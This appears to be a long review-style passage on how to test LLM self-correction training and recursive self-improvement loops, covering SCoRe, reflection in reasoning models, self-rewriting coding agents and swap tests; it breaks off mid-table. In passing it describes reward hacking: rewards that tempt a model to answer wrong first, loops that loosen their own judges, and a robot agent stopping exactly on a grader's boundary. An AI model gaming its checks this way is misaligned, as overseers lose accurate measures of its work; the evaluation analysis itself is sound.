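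The proof checker Lean cannot check that a formal statement means what its author intended. *VeriLogic* (2026) translates logic problems into a form that Lean can check. On six sets of problems, translation raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 80.7% to 90.0%, and revision with Lean's feedback raised it to 92.6%. The full system, which also included extra training, reached 96.5%. Some of the remaining errors may be faulty translations, in which the conclusion follows from premises that differ from the original ones. The rise from 90.0% to 92.6% also combines the effect of Lean's feedback with that of trying again.

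An accepted proof is strong evidence that a model and a checker together can solve a problem, but it shows almost nothing about how well the model judges its own work. To measure that, an experimenter can ask the model to predict whether each draft will pass, then run Lean and compare the predictions with the results.

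## Testing models trained to correct themselves

Huang and colleagues' negative results from 2023 came from models that had not been trained to revise their answers. Repair and damage rates depend on a model's training as well as its prompt, so the right training could raise the repair rate and lower the damage rate. Training can also use the answer key legitimately, because a program can use it to reward correct revisions during training and then be removed before the test.

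Training a model to correct itself can change its first answers as well as its revised ones, whereas a revision prompt leaves the first answers as they were. The gap in quality between first and revised answers can therefore grow after training because the revised answers got better or because the first answers got worse.

### Why imitating corrections failed

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method called SCoRe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They first tried supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered each competition problem twice. Between attempts, it always received the same instruction, which said there might be an error and asked it to correct any error.

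They built the examples in two ways. STaR used the model's own transcripts in which a wrong first answer became right. Pair-SFT paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem, even though the model had not written the right answer as a revision of the wrong one. Each method also had a version with extra examples in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes. The table gives results on 500 test problems. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

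| Training | First answer | Revised answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, extra examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, extra examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The best supervised version gained 1.8 points from its first answer to its second, mainly because it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones than the untrained model did. When trained with the extra examples, Pair-SFT never changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse.

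One reason the gains vanish is that the training examples contain the original model's mistakes, while the trained model makes different ones. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers and worse at correcting its own. On code, Pair-SFT likewise raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell by 1.8 points when the trained model revised its own programs. Correcting another model's mistakes is therefore a poor test of self-correction.

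The other cause is what Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to write its best answer first and then barely change it. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise on its current mistakes, but it doesn't prevent this collapse, because on the training problems a model can get as much reward by answering correctly and copying the answer as by learning to revise. In their test of ordinary reinforcement learning, the first and second answers both improved, but the gap between them didn't widen.

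### How SCoRe works

SCoRe trains a model in two stages. The first stage rewards only a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps the first answers close to the original model's. The model still makes its usual mistakes on the first attempt, so it has to correct them to increase its reward.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be 1 if the first and revised answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. Leaving out a small penalty for drifting from the original model, the reward is:

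**reward for the revised answer = *r*₂ + 10 × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)**

In SCoRe, the second answer receives a reward of 11 if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if it keeps a right one, 0 if it is still wrong, and −10 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. This seems to encourage the model to get the first answer wrong on purpose. SCoRe reduces that incentive by crediting each answer only with its own immediate reward, so the first answer receives *r*₁, the reward for its own correctness, and none of the bonus for improvement.

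One of the problems the model corrected involved finding a remainder. The model correctly reduced the expression to 4 × 6 × 8, or 192, but then gave the remainder after dividing by 7 as 1. In its second answer, it replaced the 8 with 1, which doesn't change the remainder, and correctly found that 24 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 3.

The paper's headline result for mathematics is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. When instructed to correct itself, the original model lost 11.2 points of accuracy between its first and second answers, while the model trained with SCoRe gained 4.4. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore comes from eliminating the original model's loss. The share of wrong first answers that were repaired rose from about 10% to 14.5%, and the share of correct first answers that were spoiled fell from 30% to 2.3%. SCoRe repaired 29 answers and spoiled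 7. If the two outcomes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 3,000 tests.

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro to correct its own code on one benchmark and tested it on another, HumanEval. The trained model's accuracy rose from 52.4% on its first answer to 64.6% on its second, while the original model's rose from 53.7% to 56.7%.

### SCoRe against ordinary training and voting

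The most informative control was a model trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded a single answer. Kumar and colleagues tried to give every training method the same number of samples and updates. When the control model answered once, it scored 61.8% on the mathematics problems, only 2.6 points below SCoRe's revised answers, or 13 problems out of 500. Without results for each problem, we can't distinguish that difference from chance. When the control model had to revise its answers, its accuracy fell to 59.4%, so SCoRe's training on corrections did change how its model revised.

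They also compared revision with voting at a budget of 32 solutions per problem. Voting over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. Prompted methods did much worse against voting. But the budget counts only solutions and leaves out the computation needed to reread the first one before revising it. They also didn't report a vote by the model trained only on single answers, whose first answers were better.

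The evidence for SCoRe's individual parts is weaker. Accuracy rose 4.4 points from the first answer to the second with the full method, 2.2 points without the first stage, and 2.6 points without the bonus. Single runs on 500 problems cannot reliably establish differences of about two points. SCoRe also trained the model to make only one revision. In a test with ten attempts, accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off.

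### Later training methods

Behaviour collapse has also appeared in chart-to-code generation. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart. When training rewarded both attempts from the start, the model repeated its first program in 46.9% of cases and improved only 3.4% of charts. If the first program already runs, a different one is more likely to lose reward than to gain it. Revision was much stronger when training began by rewarding only the second attempt, as in SCoRe.

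*PAG* (2025) has no separate first stage. It trains one model in two roles together, alternating between solving problems and judging its own solutions. *S²R* (2025) also trains a model to check itself, and defines two useful measures. Verification accuracy is the share of the model's verdicts that are right, and error recall is the share of wrong answers that it flags. A model that is right on 90% of problems and approves every answer has 90% verification accuracy but zero error recall, so a paper needs to report both.

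Reinforcement learning needs some existing ability to build on. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that it did not produce self-correction in Korean in models whose Korean reasoning was weak. The test used 200 problems that the models had first answered incorrectly, so it could measure whether they fixed wrong answers but not whether they changed correct answers to wrong ones.

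*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) credits reinforcement learning, rather than supervised training, with making self-correction usable. But the two can work together. In *R³L* (2026), agents earned more reward when they reflected and tried again than on their first attempts throughout training, and the paper attributes this partly to supervised training on verified corrections. Those gains were measured during training, so they don't show how well the agents perform on new tasks.

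### When the gap grows for the wrong reason

A simple identity shows why the gap between answers is a poor measure of success:

**change in gap = change in revised accuracy − change in first accuracy**

Suppose a model scores 60% on both its first and revised answers. One kind of training lowers the first score to 45% and leaves the second at 60%, which creates a 15-point gap without improving the final answers. Another kind raises the scores to 68% and 69%, so the gap is only one point, but the final score is nine points higher than before training.

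*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) compared rewards for training a model to correct its own code. When the reward was only the second answer's score minus the first's, training often raised it by making the first answer worse. When the reward depended only on the second answer, the model did not learn to correct itself. The final reward was the difference plus half the first answer's score.

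Training a model to correct itself can improve its first attempts without making a second attempt much more useful. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) describes a method in which a model reflects on a failed attempt and tries again, and training rewards only the words of the reflection. On function-calling tasks, a second attempt added 4.5% on average before training and 4.7% afterwards, yet almost all the trained models did better with one attempt than the untrained ones did with two. The second attempt could not lower the score, because the model retried only failed tasks.

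SCoRe passes this check. In mathematics, revised accuracy rose by 23.0 points and first-answer accuracy by 7.4, which gives the 15.6-point change in the gap. In code, the gap widened by 9.1 points, of which 1.2 came from a drop in first-answer accuracy equivalent to two problems.

A paper about correction training therefore needs to report first and revised accuracy for three models:

1. the original model
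2. the model trained on corrections
3. a control trained on the same questions for the same number of updates, with ordinary solutions in place of corrections

The trained model's revised answers should beat the best score of either of the others, including votes over several answers at the same cost.

### An audit with matched training

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, ran such a control. Their subject was self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of a model sees a worked solution and acts as a teacher for the model being trained. In one experiment they trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on corrections from this teacher, and chose the corrections carefully:

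1. GPT-5.6 Sol found an error in one of the model's failed solutions and wrote a repair instruction that did not reveal the answer.
2. The teacher, with the worked solution and the instruction in view, continued from the error.
3. The researchers kept continuations that reached the right answer and made sense without the worked solution, and used the shortest for each question.
4. The student trained on these for 48 updates.

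The matched control used the same questions, number of updates and length limit. Its examples were the shortest correct solutions that the original model had written from scratch. All figures for trained models are averages over three runs.

| Model and training | Recovery from an error | Held-out questions from the start | Five competition sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 91.5% | 88.0% | 60.4% |
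| 4B, matched control | 88.3% | 88.7% | 59.7% |
| 4B, corrections | 87.7% | 87.2% | 53.2% |
| 8B, original | 86.3% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| 8B, matched control | 86.9% | 88.1% | 63.4% |
| 8B, corrections | 86.9% | 90.6% | 60.1% |

Both models got better at predicting the text of held-out corrections, but neither recovered from errors more often than its matched control. The 4B model's recovery rate fell by 3.8 points after training on corrections and by 3.2 points after training on ordinary solutions, so the corrections themselves probably did not cause the drop.

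On the competition sets, correction training lowered accuracy by 7.25 points for the 4B model and 2.42 points for the 8B model. Matched training, the control, changed it by −0.71 and +0.86 points, so repeated training on a small set of questions can't explain the decline.

In a stricter test with the 4B model, both kinds of training example started from the same errors and had matching lengths. The model scored 59.5% on the competition sets after training on its own successful recoveries and 53.2% after training on the teacher's corrections. Something in the teacher's text lowered the score. It may have taught the model to stop too early, since the share of competition responses that reached the length limit fell from 2.6% to 0.2%.

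The recovery test was small, with 25 held-out questions for one model and 20 for the other, and the original models already solved most of them. Correction training did beat matched training by 2.5 points when the 8B model solved held-out questions from the start, but the interval for that difference accounts only for variation between training runs, not for the choice of 20 questions. The experiment also doesn't test SCoRe, because it used supervised training on text written by a better-informed teacher. Its results fit Kumar and colleagues' finding that imitating corrections is not enough to teach self-correction.

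The audit also measured recovery from an error separately from recognition of it. Seeing the worked solution raised the teacher's recovery rate by 22.5 to 26 points. But even with that solution, the teacher flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the partial solutions that contained an error. It could apparently solve the problem again without finding the mistake, so a high recovery rate does not prove that a model detects errors.

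### Reflection inside reasoning models

Reasoning models revise within one long output, so there is no separate second call to score. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the comparison between first and later answers from the text. A language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and everything after the first such line counted as reflection. People checked a sample of 426 marked answers and judged 94% to be correctly identified. The study covered eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 outputs from each on five mathematics benchmarks.

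More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

The 90% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because a model that already has the right answer should confirm it. If the first candidate is right 80% of the time, a three-point gain from reflection removes 15% of the errors. Cutting reflection short gives a better measure of its value. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B after one or three candidate answers, depending on the question, it used 24.5% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 81.8%, which is nearly a fifth more wrong answers. They did not test whether using the saved tokens for extra attempts would make up the loss. Their method also misses any correction that a model makes before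 it states a candidate answer.

To test what models learn from examples of reflection, the same researchers trained two models on outputs that stopped at either the first candidate answer or the sixth, using 28 million tokens in each case. The longer examples raised final accuracy by 4.05 points more than the shorter ones did, but 3.75 of those points came from better first candidates. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. In the smaller one, it raised the accuracy of first candidates by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1 points.

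Training on examples of successful correction did not help either. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training outputs in which reflection fixed a wrong answer, from zero to 100%. The trained models' chance of fixing a wrong candidate answer stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend. Training on reflection can evidently make a model more accurate without making it better at correcting its answers.

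*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning. Every model sometimes recovered, including those without special reasoning training, but all except DeepSeek's R1 lost substantial accuracy. One reasoning model, QwQ, did worse when it had to continue reasoning it had not written. Models may therefore recover differently from planted errors than from their own.

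### An open-ended task

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models, five of them reasoning models, on a task with many acceptable answers, unlike a mathematics problem. The models had to write four trick questions of a kind psychologists use, each with a single right answer and a tempting wrong one, without copying known examples. Three other models graded the questions, and a question failed if any of them objected.

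The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1% after reflection. But the models retried only questions that graders had marked wrong, so the rate could not fall. Much of the gain did not require reflection, because a plain retry did about as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection. The third kind, in which the model explained the failure, did somewhat better.

When a retry failed again, it broke the same kind of rule 85.4% of the time. Random matching would have produced 74.7%, because a few kinds of failure are very common. The models often correctly stated the rule against copying and then copied anyway. The graders agreed only moderately with human reviewers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

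Reasoning models had no advantage over the others. The paper suggests they may even have gained less, but the average gain in its results for individual models is about 21.6 points in both groups.

### Tasks where revision helps

Some recent results are clearly positive. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested prompted revision on tasks chosen because a second look might help. The model received no outside feedback and revised every answer. In one task, it had to choose true or false for each variable to make a logical formula true, which is hard to solve but easy to check.

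| Model | Logical formulas | Hard reasoning, open answers | Expert exam, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

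All the gains in the first two columns were statistically significant. Revision changed at most 2.1% of all the formula answers from right to wrong. Across 23 kinds of reasoning task, gains tended to be larger where model judges rated the answers as easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. On the open reasoning tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the version of Gemini Pro in the first two columns, changed only 0.4% of answers from right to wrong and corrected 1.8%. This is an improvement on 2023 models, though Gemini 3 Pro Preview is no longer among the leading models.

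The exam results deserve more caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points there even though revision made 77% of its right answers wrong, because it had so few right answers to begin with. A random guess among five options is right 20% of the time, so a model that starts at 11% on such questions could improve by replacing its answers at random. In a word game, Haiku changed its clue on about 99% of turns and scored lower. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with plain retries or voting that used the same number of tokens, so their results show that a second pass can help but not that it is the best use of those tokens.

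Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*, show that a model can also correct its own grading. GPT-5-mini judged whether individual steps in mathematical solutions were sound. The researchers compared some of its verdicts with expert labels, told it how much too strict it had been, and had it grade other steps again. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%. The feedback depends on expert labels, so this is not intrinsic self-correction, but the labels come from different steps and do not reveal the test answers.

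Experts considered 91.6% of the steps sound, so a grader that approved everything would have scored higher than LUCID. On a set with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, which is within noise. The feedback made the grader less strict but hardly better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. It still has value, because flipping verdicts without rereading the steps matched LUCID's accuracy but discarded many correct detections of errors that LUCID kept.

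Trained verifiers, models trained to judge answers or steps, did slightly better than LUCID at detecting errors and on balanced accuracy, but their overall accuracy was lower. They need access to a model's weights, whereas LUCID needs only prompts. LUCID also checks its effect on fresh expert labels and cancels a correction that does not help, as it did on a set of logic problems.

These studies passed different controls, and only SCoRe faced a vote at a matched budget:

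| Study | Was the answer key kept out of revision? | Control for other causes | Equal-cost comparison | Check on chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Yes | Training on single answers | Voting, counted in solutions | None for repeated training runs |
| Qiu and Agarwal | Yes, in the recovery test | Matched training on ordinary solutions | None | Three training runs |
| Kang and colleagues | Yes | Training sets of equal size | None | Several outputs per question on the smaller sets |
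| Weatherhead and colleagues | No, graders chose what to retry | Plain retry | None | Eight sessions per model |
| Stav and colleagues | Yes | None for a second attempt | None | Paired significance tests |
| Murugaboopathy and colleagues | Yes, labels came from other steps | Changes made without rereading | None | Four runs on the main benchmark |

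## Testing systems that rewrite themselves over many rounds

Some systems keep their revisions as new model weights, prompts or code, and then revise the result again. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* orders revisions by how long they last. A revised answer lasts for one task, an update to the weights during use lasts for a session, and a change to the harness lasts indefinitely. The harness is the code around a model that controls its prompts, tools, memory and steps.

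A mistake can do more harm when a system keeps its changes. A model that spoils a right answer loses one question, but an agent that deletes a useful check from its own code may do worse on every later task, and later revisions start from the damaged version. A loop can change its improver, the part that proposes changes, as well as the system that does the tasks. It may even change the judge that decides which changes to keep, as happened in 14 of 90 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined. Scores from different rounds then can't be compared directly, and a rise may mean only that the judge became more lenient.

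### Five claims and their tests

Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish five claims that papers on self-rewriting systems make, and each needs its own test. Each test must use tasks and a grader that the rewriting loop did not use to make its choices.

| Claim | Test | Weaker evidence that does not establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Audit the first and final systems at the same budget | A rise in the score that guided the loop, or a count of accepted changes |
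| Gains accumulate | Audit the version kept after each round on one fixed set of tasks | The loop's own scores for each round, or one audit at the end |
| Gains repeat | Run the whole loop at least twice from the same start and audit each result | Several evaluations of one final system |
| The improver is better | Run an earlier and a later improver from the same starting system at the same budget, and audit what each produces (a swap test) | A better final system, or the mere ability to edit the improver |
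| Gains compound | Repeat the swap test over several rounds, and show that the improver's advantage grows | A few rounds of rising scores |

These claims do not imply one another. Suppose a system's audited score rises from 60% to 82% in the first round, then falls to 80% and 79% in the next two. The final system is better than the original, but all of the improvement came in the first round. Or suppose one run of a loop gains 9 points and two others gain nothing. Repeatedly testing the first run's final system would confirm the 9-point gain but would not show that the loop usually fails.

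The first three claims can hold for a loop whose improver never changes, and many useful systems need no more than that. But a developer who credits the loop itself with the gain must also compare the loop with another use of the same resources, such as a larger search with the original system.

### What 90 studies reported

Chen, Zhu and Zheng counted how often researchers run these tests. They collected the 173 preprints posted up to 17 October 2026 that used "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of these, 114 presented and tested a working loop, and 90 of those called it recursive self-improvement. The second column below covers those 90. The third covers 29 of the 114, chosen at random and coded independently by people.

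| Reported practice | 90 studies | Human-coded sample |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% |
| Audited several rounds or checkpoints | 43% | 45% |
| Compared with another method at a matched budget | 37% | 34% |
| Audited two or more full reruns | 22% | 14% |
| Described a broader scope than they tested | 30% | 55% |

Some studies in the sample mention recursive self-improvement only as motivation. Of the 22 that apply the term to their own loop, 45% tested on held-out tasks and 14% audited reruns.

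The columns differ partly because a language model helped code most of the 90 studies. It read each paper and proposed an answer to every item, such as whether the test tasks had also guided the choice of a checkpoint. A person who had not seen those answers then coded 30 papers, one of which the researchers later excluded. The person and the model disagreed on 177 of 900 items. The researchers used these disagreements to clarify their rules and recoded the studies, again with the model's help. A third reader, who did not know which of the original answers were the model's, then settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the person on 174. Outside the sample, nobody checked most of the codes individually. The remaining errors there probably make the field look better than it is, so 60% is likely too high.

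The evidence that reruns are rare is stronger. In the human-coded sample, ten studies tested on unused tasks without auditing reruns, while only two audited reruns without testing on unused tasks. One likely reason is that a rerun may mean training models or running thousands of agent tasks again. The count covers only what papers report, and it misses similar work that doesn't use the phrase. But in a separate set of 20 influential works, mostly from outside the search, only 25% audited reruns and 20% matched budgets.

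Only 26 of the 90 studies reported both the loop's own scores and an audit in a form that allowed a comparison. In 22 of those, some of the gain did not carry over to the audit. That proportion is not a failure rate, because researchers may be more likely to report both scores when they differ, and in several cases the failure concerned a baseline or a discarded version.

One robotics system kept a change only if it passed replays, trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. Yet after 123 rounds, the robot had never completed the task it was supposed to learn. The program that judged reaching movements set a spherical boundary around the target, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

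### Coding agents on unfamiliar benchmarks

Coding agents are the most common subject for this research because an agent that edits software can edit its own. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), keep an archive of agent versions, all of which use the same language model:

1. A program picks a version from the archive. DGM favours versions that scored well, and HGM favours those whose descendants did.
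2. That version reads the record of a task it failed and edits its own code.
3. The program runs the edited version on benchmark tasks and adds it to the archive with its results.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more evidence for each edit. The agent can compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its own attempt with one by an agent from another branch of the archive. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, the system raised its score on the Polyglot programming benchmark from 50.8% to 93.3%.

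Those scores come from the 60 tasks that guided the search. When the researchers froze the final agent and tested it elsewhere, it gained 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual, two sets of real software problems. The improvement therefore transfers, but the 42.5-point gain on the original tasks is a poor predictor of gains on other tasks. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the ratio between the gains does not measure how much of the original gain was luck.

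In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a loop needs task scores. In each round of their method, ELITE, the agent makes seven separate edits to copies of itself, reads the resulting code and combines the changes that seem compatible. The new version replaces the old one if it passes checks that it runs properly. DGM and HGM used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, while ELITE used none. The scores below are averages over three full runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

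| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

DGM and HGM gained 27 to 28 points on the SWE-bench Pro tasks used to guide them and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. Lucky selection could explain part of this, but ELITE gained nearly as much on SWE-bench Pro without selecting on any score, so gains of that size don't require luck. DGM and HGM may instead have made changes that help only on that kind of task. Testing them on new SWE-bench Pro tasks would distinguish the two explanations, because the gains should persist only if the agents had specialised. ELITE's advantage on the other benchmarks is also uncertain, since the percentages suggest only 50 tasks in each.

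ELITE's gains were also large because its starting agent was apparently weak, much like a first answer written from a poor prompt. In the first round of one run, six of the seven separate edits each raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to between 76.7% and 83.3%. The combined version scored 81.7%. Four more accepted updates, two of which lowered the score, brought it to 86.7%, so most of the gain came in the first round. When ELITE started from mini-swe-agent, an established agent, with Claude Opus 5.5, it gained 11.7 points on SWE-bench Pro and 6 to 8 on the other benchmarks.

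Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, provide a better test of whether gains repeat. Their method predicts which of eight proposed edits is most promising before running any of them. They compared it with HGM's selection rule and with a simpler version that uses only the parent agent's score. They ran each method 12 times from scratch, with the same number of test evaluations per run. One set of tasks guided the search, and a separate set supplied the final scores.

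On 100 held-out Python problems from HumanEval+, the starting agent with GPT-4o scored 81.2% on average. The simpler version reached 84.2%, HGM's rule 85.1% and the new method 87.0%. The new method beat the simpler version by 2.8 points (95% interval 0.7 to 5.0). Its 1.9-point lead over HGM's rule had an interval from −0.9 to 4.7, so 12 runs were not enough to rank the two. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two scored 86.6% and 86.5%. Results for the same method typically varied by 2 to 5 points between runs, so a single run of each could easily have put any of the methods first.

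The two methods' budgets match only in the number of test evaluations, which was 8,496 per run on HumanEval+. The new method also generated at least 288 proposed edits, compared with 176 for HGM's rule, so its lead would require a larger budget if the tokens used to write those edits were counted.

### Why rising scores do not reveal a better improver

Testing whether an improver has become better requires a different kind of experiment, not just more data from the same loop. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show why with two imaginary systems, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver, old or new, adds 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. If a loop uses its first improver on A and a later one on B, the later improver appears to be 0.7 better, although the two would do equally well on either system.

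In a real loop, B might be an agent that has just gained the ability to run its own code, which makes many further improvements easy, whichever improver proposes them. Conversely, a better improver may add less than its predecessor if the easy gains have already been made. Each round pairs one improver with one system, so the scores don't show what the other improver would have done with the same system.

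A swap test supplies the missing observation:

1. Save the system at some point in the run, along with the earlier and later improvers.
2. Make two copies of the system. They must be identical, since two different systems with equal scores may differ in how easy they are to improve, as A and B do.
3. Let each improver work on one copy with the same budget.
4. Audit both results, and repeat the procedure to measure the variation between runs.

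The second step rules out some comparisons that look fair. In one study, the improver took its accumulated research notes to new tasks, and those notes contained parts of solutions. A better result could have come from the notes rather than from a better way of proposing changes.

Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed a better improver. A person who had not seen the earlier codes examined their comparisons separately:

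| Comparison reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Swap test at a matched budget | 4 |
| Swap test without a stated matched budget | 3 |
| Full run with a changing improver against a full run with a fixed one | 7 |
| Some other comparison, such as a changing against a fixed judge | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Of the 23 studies with a comparison, 22 favoured the proposed method, but most of the comparisons did not test the claim directly. For example, comparing the method with a full run that uses a fixed improver tests whether letting the improver change is worthwhile overall. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so the comparison does not show which improver would improve the same system more.

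A swap test's result also depends on its conditions, including which language model is used. In STOP, an early system that rewrites the program it uses to improve other programs, the rewritten improver did better than the original with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

### A positive swap test

In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) report one of the four matched swap tests. Their system can create training data, edit the harness or train the model's weights. A scheduler decides which to do next, and after each round another component revises the scheduler's instructions. One language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fills all these roles. The researchers tested the results on sealed tasks from four benchmarks covering computer tasks, software, science and contest mathematics, and averaged the scores over five runs.

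The first round raised the average score by 10.9 points. With the same budget, running the three operations in a fixed order raised it by 7.3 points and running them in a random order raised it by 4.5, so some of the gain came from the scheduler rather than the extra computation.

For the swap test, the researchers made two copies of the system from the first round. The original improver added 4.9 points to one copy, and the revised improver added 7.2 to the other. The revised improver did better on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Both the differences and the tests are small. The largest difference, on 60 mathematics problems, amounts to two more right answers per run. Chance is a less likely explanation because the benchmarks agree, but the result comes from only one model at one point in its development.

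The system gained 10.9 points in the first round with the original improver and 7.2 in the second with the revised one. The second gain was smaller because the system had become harder to improve, and the original improver would have gained even less in that round. Without the swap test, the smaller gain would have wrongly suggested that the revised improver was worse.

Tan and colleagues continued both paths for five rounds and describe the result as compounding. The total gain was 26.2 points with revisions to the improver and 20.7 without, and the gap widened in every round. But the gain per round shrank on both paths, from 7.2 to 1.4 points with revisions and from 4.9 to 0.7 without. The advantage per round therefore fell from 2.3 to 0.7 points, although it grew from about 1.5 to 2 as a ratio. Whether the gains compound depends on which quantity is expected to grow, which Chen, Zhu and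 Zheng ask researchers to state. Only the first comparison between the paths is a swap test, because the systems being improved were different after the second round.

### AIDE²

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran one of the most carefully controlled loops so far. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks by repeatedly editing code and measuring the result. Each step works as follows:

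1. An outer agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent, with their grades, and rewrites the best one.
2. The rewritten agent works on tasks of three kinds: training machine-learning models, solving contest-style optimisation problems and improving other agents' harnesses. For each task it has a fixed budget in dollars, which covers its own tokens and the cost of running its code. It sees a public score for every attempt and submits one solution.
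3. A program scores the submitted solutions on private data and averages the results into a grade.
4. If the grade is higher than the current best, the rewritten agent becomes the version that the next step edits.

An agent can't raise its grade by using more resources, because the budget is fixed, or by fitting its solutions to the public score, because the grade depends on private data. The private data mattered in practice, since about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score but not on the private one.

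However, the private data protects only one of the two loops. The research agent never sees the grade, but the outer agent does, and the outer loop keeps the rewrite with the highest grade. The grade is therefore a development score when used to choose between rewrites, and luck can inflate it.

#### Seven accepted rewrites

The main run tried 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more runs with the same procedure accepted two and four rewrites.

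As calculated earlier, a loop that tries 99 useless changes accepts about 4.2 of them by luck on average. It accepts seven or more in about 11% of runs. The three AIDE² runs accepted 13 changes in total, and chance would produce about 12.6 if each run tried 99 rewrites. The number of accepted changes is therefore not evidence of improvement.

It also isn't evidence that the loop failed. Many of the proposed rewrites made the agent clearly worse and some did not run, so fewer than 99 had a fair chance of setting a record. Lucky records also become rarer as a run goes on. Chance would produce about 2.3 records after the first nine proposals, and the main run had five. That is mildly encouraging, but the count doesn't distinguish real improvements from lucky ones.

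The rise in the grade is hard to interpret for the same reason. If each grade had a standard error of 0.03, choosing the best of 100 equally good agents would raise the grade by 0.075 on average. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small relative to the variation between runs, but that doesn't show whether the noise is close to 0.03. They also warn that a rewrite accepted by luck can misdirect the rest of the search, because every later step builds on it.

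#### Four outside benchmarks

The outside benchmarks are much stronger evidence because they had no influence on which rewrites were kept, so an agent with a lucky grade would have no advantage on them. The researchers tested the first agent, the best at step 47, the final one from step 85 and the engineers' agent. Higher scores are better on every benchmark, and each score is given with its standard error.

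| Agent | ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | MLE-Bench (machine learning) | FML-Bench (research code) | WeatherBench 2 (weather model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
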